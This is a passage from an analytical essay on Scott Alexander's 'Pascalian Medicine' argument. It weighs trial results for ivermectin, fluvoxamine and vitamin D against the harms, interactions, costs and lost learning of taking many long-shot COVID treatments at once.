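Several large trials have tested three of Alexander's candidates. TOGETHER and the American trials ACTIV-6 and COVID-OUT compared ivermectin and fluvoxamine with placebos in patients who were ill at home. PRINCIPLE, in Britain, compared ivermectin with usual care, so its patients knew what they were taking. CORONAVIT offered British adults a vitamin D test, and supplements if their level was low, to see whether this prevented infections.

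| Trial | Treatment | People | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER | Ivermectin | 1,358 | 14.7% needed hospital or prolonged emergency care, against 16.3% on placebo |
| ACTIV-6 | Ivermectin, higher dose | 1,206 | Median recovery time of 11 days in both groups |
| PRINCIPLE | Ivermectin | 5,413 | Recovery about two days sooner, with no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths |
| TOGETHER | Fluvoxamine | 1,497 | 11% needed hospital or prolonged emergency care, against 16% on placebo |
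| ACTIV-6 | Fluvoxamine, higher dose | 1,175 | Median recovery time of 10 days in both groups |
| CORONAVIT | Vitamin D | 6,200 | 3.0% to 3.6% caught COVID, against 2.6% with no offer |

COVID-OUT, which had 1,323 participants across its different treatments, found no significant benefit from ivermectin or fluvoxamine. The two-day faster recovery in PRINCIPLE is the best result for ivermectin, but patients reported their own recovery and knew they were getting the drug, so a placebo effect could explain the difference. In a Brazilian trial of about 240 hospital patients, the median stay was seven days with or without a large dose of vitamin D. Nobody seems to have tested curcumin on a comparable scale.

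These results make large benefits unlikely, but they don't rule out small ones. In TOGETHER, 21 people died with ivermectin and 24 with placebo, a 12% reduction that could easily be chance. In I-TECH, a Malaysian trial of 490 patients, three people died with ivermectin and ten without, although slightly more of the ivermectin patients became severely ill. Alexander reported that pooled analyses no longer showed any effect on deaths once they included the newer trials. Even so, his 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that ivermectin works, the same figure that first raised the problem in the case of curcumin.

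He also gave up on fluvoxamine and called repurposing old drugs for COVID "a big wash". That goes too far, because dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators in RECOVERY, a large British hospital trial. But dexamethasone was never one of the twenty harmless pills, and doctors learned from a trial which patients it helps.

### How often treatments work

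One reader defended the 5% figure by noting that fluvoxamine was one success out of about twenty promising candidates. Fluvoxamine later failed, so that defence no longer holds, but this is only modest evidence for a lower figure because most of the twenty never had a large trial.

Broader records give a better base rate, the share of comparable treatments that turn out to work. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence* (Howick and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,567 treatments from a respected collection of medical reviews and found high-quality evidence of benefit for 5.6%. That is a minimum, because many of the others lacked good evidence either way. The trade group BIO found that 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 were on course to win approval.

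Both figures are close to Alexander's 5%, which counts against starting at 0.1%. But a company usually has a specific reason to think a drug will treat a disease before it pays for human trials, and reviewers tend to look at treatments that doctors already take seriously. Curcumin, with its misleading laboratory results, belongs to a much less promising group. Nobody has counted how often treatments in that group work, so 0.1% is also a guess. It is a better guess than 5% for onions, and probably for curcumin, but a drug with a plausible mechanism and one good trial should start higher.

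Ivermectin has since become a real version of the onion story, though no farmer had to pay for it because the drug was already famous from COVID. In January 2025 the actor Mel Gibson said on Joe Rogan's podcast that three friends with advanced cancer were now free of it, and the conversation turned to ivermectin and another antiparasitic drug as the reason. Ivermectin had killed cancer cells in years of laboratory studies, but no large trial had shown that it helps patients. One of Alexander's readers had remarked about such studies that "everything kills cancer cells in a petri dish". If that is even roughly true, ivermectin would have passed the test whether or not it treats cancer, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

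## The case that harms and costs grow as treatments are added

In *Pascalian Medicine*, Alexander used ivermectin to show how a drug with an excellent safety record can still kill someone. The larvae of *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm of Central Africa, live in the blood, usually without causing much trouble. Ivermectin kills them all at once, and Alexander says the immune system then overreacts to the dead larvae and damages the brain. *Ivermectin to reduce malaria transmission I*, a review of the drug's safety, says the mechanism is unclear but that the sudden killing may play a part.

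The danger depends heavily on how many larvae a person carries. *Revisiting the Loa loa microfilaremia thresholds* (Boullé, Pion and colleagues, 2025) combined two trials in Cameroon in which 10,506 people took ivermectin. None of the 7,534 people without larvae in their blood had a serious reaction, but 28 of the 111 people with more than 50,000 larvae per millilitre did.

From 1990 to 2017, the programme that donates ivermectin received reports of more than 500 of these brain reactions, about 60 of them fatal. *Ivermectin to reduce malaria transmission* counts over two billion donated treatments, or about one reported death per 36 million. Many cases probably went unreported, and the first dose carries most of the risk because it clears most of the larvae. But even a rate a hundred times higher would be far below 1 in 11,000, the risk of death that cancels the benefit of a 5% long shot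 for an average COVID patient. Where people carry the worm, brain reactions affect between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 900 of those treated. If 12% of them die, as in the reported cases, the risk of death could be as high as about 1 in 7,600, which would outweigh the benefit.

A doctor can ask whether a patient has lived in Central Africa, but a patient ordering pills alone has to know that this matters. Most supplements also have much less safety data than ivermectin. If 1,000 people take a pill in a trial and none of them die, the true risk of death could still be as high as 1 in 330. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 11,000 with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 people without a death.

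The dose matters too. A reader of Astral Codex Ten described a Brazilian COVID trial of chloroquine, a close relative of hydroxychloroquine, in which the investigators confused the weight of the whole compound with the weight of its active part. As a result, they gave patients twice the intended dose, which the reader thought probably killed a few of them.

### Algernon's law

Alexander thought researchers were more likely to discover unexpected risks in these substances than unexpected benefits. His reason was Algernon's law, the presumption that evolution has already made the easy improvements to the body, so a simple addition seldom helps much.

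A reader who sometimes works on performance car engines said that making random changes to one almost always makes it worse. Another replied that living things are much more tolerant than engines, since people can survive for a while on almost pure fat or pure sugar. The first reader agreed, but said that if the body copes easily with more or less of a substance, changing the amount probably doesn't do much. A drug strong enough to help can usually also do harm.

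That is a problem for anyone who estimates the chances of benefit and harm separately. Alexander's list selects for pills that are both harmless and powerful, a rare combination. Fluvoxamine, his best example, was arguably never harmless, and one reader who prescribes it said that patients tolerate it much less well than similar antidepressants.

The law has large exceptions. Evolution fitted the body to conditions that many people no longer live in, so correcting a deficiency can help. One reader calculated that the daily dose of vitamin D in a Spanish COVID trial was about what a person would make in two hours of strong sun without a shirt. Hunter-gatherers probably got that much sun, but office workers don't. Other improvements may have used more calories than our ancestors could spare, but food is now plentiful.

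Serious illness is another exception, because a dying patient's body is already failing at something it needs to do. A drug that kills a germ also doesn't have to improve on the body's design, so antibiotics are only weak evidence against the law. The law is a stronger reason to doubt pills that claim to boost a healthy immune system. One reader suggested that immune responses evolved to be low to save energy, so a well-fed patient might benefit from raising them. Another replied that the worst COVID cases often involve too strong an immune response, which doctors suppress with dexamethasone.

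### Supplements that did harm

In the 1980s, beta-carotene seemed a promising way to prevent lung cancer, because people who ate more fruit and vegetables rich in it, or had more of it in their blood, were less likely to get the disease. Researchers in Finland then gave 29,133 male smokers beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo every day for five to eight years. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reported that the men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancers and 8% more deaths than those who didn't.

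CARET, an American trial, tested beta-carotene together with vitamin A in 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer, including smokers and asbestos workers. The investigators stopped the treatment 21 months early after finding 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths among those taking it, according to *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (1996). The American College of Cardiology's *The Beta Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial* (2010) gives a margin of error of 3% to 33% for the increase in deaths.

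A third trial, of 22,071 American doctors, found no such harm. Only 11% of the doctors smoked, and the *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* reports 85 lung cancers with beta-carotene and 93 without. Researchers still don't understand well whom the supplement harms, according to *The effect of β-carotene on the mortality of male smokers*. The expected-value case for beta-carotene would have been strongest for smokers, because they had the most lung cancer to prevent.

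Vitamin E is an even more awkward case than curcumin, because its early evidence was much better and came from a large randomized trial. *Prostate cancer and supplementation with alpha-tocopherol and beta-carotene* (1998) reported that the Finnish men who took vitamin E had 32% fewer prostate cancers and 41% fewer deaths from the disease. But SELECT, a trial of 35,533 relatively healthy men, found the opposite with a much larger dose. *Vitamin E and the risk of prostate cancer* (2011) reported that 620 men taking vitamin E in that trial had developed prostate cancer, compared with 529 on placebo, or about one extra case for every hundred men.

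The increase in SELECT became clear only after extended follow-up. ecancer's *Vitamin E supplements increase risk of prostate cancer* quotes the investigators as suggesting that both too little and too much of a nutrient may be harmful. If so, the deficiency exception to Algernon's law applies only to people who have a deficiency. These trials lasted for years, though, so they are a stronger warning for someone like Kurzweil than for a COVID patient who takes pills for a week.

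Alexander replied that ivermectin and vitamin D are well studied, and that at some point the remaining doubt becomes too small to outweigh the chance of benefit. He called it "the coward's way out" to keep adjusting the figure for unknown dangers until it gives the answer one already wanted. He accepted, though, that doubts about studies apply in both directions. As he recalled, one study had linked ivermectin to deaths among elderly people with scabies, and later studies did not confirm the link. His reply holds for a short course of ivermectin, given the numbers he had in 2021. Since then, large trials have lowered the chance that it helps, while its risks are about the same.

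### Twenty at once

The 64% chance that at least one of the twenty treatments works assumes that they work or fail independently. One reader compared this to bankers' assumption about mortgages before 2008. A single loan to a risky borrower might have a 30% chance of failing, but if the outcomes of 10,000 such loans are independent, almost exactly 3,000 will fail, and the bundle looks safe. The bundles collapsed because the loans shared a weakness and failed together.

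Some of Alexander's treatments share a supposed mechanism as well as weak studies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the kind of evidence behind all twenty is sound. If it is, each treatment has a 50% chance of working, and if it is not, none of them work. Each treatment still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 10%, compared with 64% if their chances were independent.

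The lost variety matters because ten working drugs do not save ten times as many patients as one. Each can save only patients who would have died despite taking the others. The table is based on the assumption that each working treatment removes 30% of the remaining risk of death.

| Pills taken | Pairs that could interact | Expected cut in deaths, independent chances | Expected cut in deaths, shared weakness |
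|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 26% | 9.6% |

With a shared weakness, the twentieth pill adds less than 0.07 percentage points to the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 1.5 for the first. For a patient with a 0.6% risk of dying who values their life at $10 million, the twentieth pill is worth about $41. A 1 in 240,000 chance that the pill kills them would cancel that benefit.

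Harms don't taper off in the same way. A reader imagined 200 treatments, each with a 5% chance of curing a survivable illness and a 0.25% chance of killing or seriously harming the patient. Someone who took them all would almost certainly be cured, but would also have about a 39% chance of death or serious harm (the reader incorrectly put it at 41%). A risk of 1 in 400 is very high for a pill that anyone would call harmless. If each treatment's risk were 1 in 100,000, the total would be only 0.2%. Still, the men taking vitamin E in SELECT ran a risk of about 1 in 100 from one ordinary supplement.

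Several readers thought that the combined harm of many pills might exceed the sum of their separate harms. Pills may help in many different ways, but the liver clears a large share of them through a few common pathways. Twenty doses, each harmless alone, could together act like an overdose of one, and studies of the pills one at a time would never reveal it. Elizabeth van Nostrand, who favours trying many supplements, also warned that a big enough load can overwhelm even a healthy liver. One reader's great-grandmother took 150 pills a day and died in her sixties after her liver wore out. Her case can't show that the pills were to blame, but the reader's grandfather, a professor of endocrinology, had warned her that this would happen.

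Interactions are a separate problem. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious interaction, twenty drugs would carry a risk of about 1.9% and a hundred a risk of about 39%. Alexander wasn't very worried, because serious interactions are rarer than most laypeople think and usually predictable, though he admitted that taking twenty drugs at once is almost unstudied. A reader supported him by arguing that people eat tens of thousands of different chemicals a day, so if 1 in 10,000 pairs were dangerous, ordinary meals would be deadly. But people have had millennia to learn which foods are safe, while researchers choose drugs because they act on the body in small doses.

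The vitamin trials give some direct evidence, since they tested supplements both alone and together. The Finnish researchers found no sign that vitamin E and beta-carotene interacted to affect lung cancer. In SELECT, 555 men taking vitamin E plus selenium developed prostate cancer, fewer than among those taking vitamin E alone. These results support Alexander's view, although *The effect of β-carotene on the mortality of male smokers* argues that vitamins C and E do change what beta-carotene does. The trials also cover only two or three of the 190 possible pairs.

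Other examples from readers show that powerful drugs can have powerful interactions. Some old antidepressants can kill a patient who eats aged cheese. The COVID drug Paxlovid depends on an interaction in which one of its two ingredients stops the liver from destroying the other. Drugs can also cancel each other out. According to one reader, researchers considered the antipsychotic haloperidol for COVID because it blocks a certain receptor, but fluvoxamine activates the same receptor, so a patient taking both might get the benefit of neither.

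Even without interactions, long lists of drugs are hard to manage. A reader who had reviewed hundreds of patient charts said a nursing home gave their grandmother daily drugs for both constipation and diarrhoea. She was also taking blood pressure pills although her blood pressure was low. The reader blamed the drugs' intended effects, and said the grandmother became more energetic when the family stopped several of them.

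Alexander suggested that if twenty drugs together are dangerous, a patient might take only the one or two most promising. A reader suggested taking a few that are the most promising and most "differently" promising. In the table, three pills provide about 40% of the benefit of twenty when all share a weakness, and only three pairs could interact instead of 190. Choosing three with different mechanisms and unrelated researchers behind them would make them less likely to fail for the same reason. Doctors already treat HIV with several drugs that attack the virus in different ways, though they have trial evidence for those combinations.

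### When everyone does it

Twenty courses of treatment at $10 each cost $200 per patient, or $200 million for a million patients. If they cut a 0.6% death rate by 9.6%, they save about 580 lives at roughly $350,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of US agencies. If each treatment has a 0.1% chance of working, they save about 36 lives at more than $5 million each. For vaccinated patients, the cost per life saved is about ten times higher. Alexander noted that American medicine already pays for worse things.

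He was more concerned that patients wouldn't take the pills. They already skip about a quarter of their prescribed drugs, and he expected many people given twenty pills to take none, not even the one that works. Suppose a proven drug halves the risk of death and doctors add the twenty long shots to it. If about 9% of patients respond by stopping all their pills, their extra deaths offset the lives that the long shots save. Putting all twenty into one pill would avoid some of this, but the pill would be very large, and regulators would treat it as a new drug that needs its own approval.

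Trust could also suffer, because patients who know that doctors hand out pills that probably do nothing may start to see every prescription as a "shot in the dark". Doctors could label the proven drugs, but no clear line separates a drug with a 90% chance of working from one with a 50% chance. A reader added that a single unexpected side effect from one of the unlikely treatments could discredit the rest of medicine.

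Some patients may also use a weakly supported treatment in place of proven care. When readers raised this concern about vaccines, Alexander answered that someone willing to take twenty drugs would take the vaccine too. That is true of such a person, but many of ivermectin's actual users were avoiding vaccines. A critical care physician who had treated dozens of COVID patients wrote that a number of them had put off monoclonal antibodies, which had good evidence at the time, because they were taking ivermectin. According to the physician, they had respiratory failure by the time they changed their minds, and they died. The physician would not have met people who took ivermectin and recovered at home, so the comment can't show how common this was. But a delay like that is a far greater harm than the $20 cost in Alexander's calculation.

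### Finding out while treating

Trying many treatments at once also harms future patients. One reader argued that careful experiments are the fastest way to learn what works, and that doctors who try everything at once give up that knowledge for a possible benefit now. Doctors bled patients and dosed them with mercury for centuries without learning that these treatments failed, because nobody compared similar patients with and without them.

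The value of a trial depends on what people would do without it. Take the earlier example of a $20 pill with a 5% chance of working, worth $18,000 to a patient if it does. If everyone would refuse the pill without proof, a trial that settles whether it works is worth about $900 per future patient. If everyone would take it anyway, the trial saves an average of only $19 per patient, because the $20 would be wasted 95% of the time. So if the pill is truly harmless, a trial is worth little to people who would take it anyway. The value rises quickly if the pill might turn out to be harmful, as beta-carotene did, or if taking it keeps patients from something better. Once everyone takes the pill, it is also hard to find an untreated comparison group.

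A platform trial avoids much of this conflict. It tests several treatments at once against a shared comparison group, dropping those that fail and adding new candidates. One reader similarly proposed that hospitals offer every COVID patient a numbered bottle containing either a drug or a placebo. Another asked whether RECOVERY, the large British hospital trial, was already a step in that direction.

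RECOVERY randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs, and within about a hundred days it showed that dexamethasone saves lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29% died with the drug and 41% without it. Among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator, the figures were 23% and 26%. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit, and 18% of them died with dexamethasone against 14% without, a difference that could be chance. Someone who took the drug at home on the small chance that it would help would have been in this last group.

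RECOVERY also tested hydroxychloroquine, one of the substances on Alexander's list, and found no benefit. Of the patients given the drug, 27% died, compared with 25% of those on usual care. Azithromycin, colchicine and aspirin failed too, while tocilizumab, an expensive arthritis drug, reduced deaths. Patients who joined had a chance of getting a treatment that might work, and later patients learned which ones did. But anyone who joins a trial may end up in the comparison group. If a coin flip decided who got the pill from the earlier example, a patient who joined the trial instead of just taking the pill would give up half of the expected gain of $880. Trials also need many patients, and a trial large enough to find a benefit can still miss a danger as rare as the one from *Loa loa*.

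### Prescribing on request

One reader proposed a compromise for patients who want to try an unlikely treatment outside a trial. Doctors would normally prescribe only what works, but if a patient asked for ivermectin or curcumin, the doctor could say that it probably won't help, check that it is unlikely to hurt, and write the prescription. Most patients would ask for only one drug, so few would take twenty. The doctor could catch dangers that the patient had missed, and fewer people would take ivermectin made for horses. The reader also hoped that treating these patients as reasonable people would rebuild some trust, and might persuade more of them to get vaccinated. Another reader said that their own doctor already worked this way.

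Others doubted that the approach would work widely. The average doctor would have to know about many supplements and might be blamed for how patients used them. One reader imagined a doctor cautiously agreeing that a supplement might work, based on studies that used 25 milligrams, and the patient then ordering 500-milligram doses online. Doctors who fear lawsuits may refuse. Alexander had considered letting a few smart doctors design Pascalian treatments for patients who wanted them, but he thought this would be so odd for a doctor to do that patients would have reason to distrust anyone who offered.

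The proposal does address the critical care physician's complaint better than refusing to prescribe ivermectin would. A doctor who prescribes it can also tell the patient that antibodies work better and have to be given early, but a patient who buys it online may not speak to a doctor until they can't breathe.
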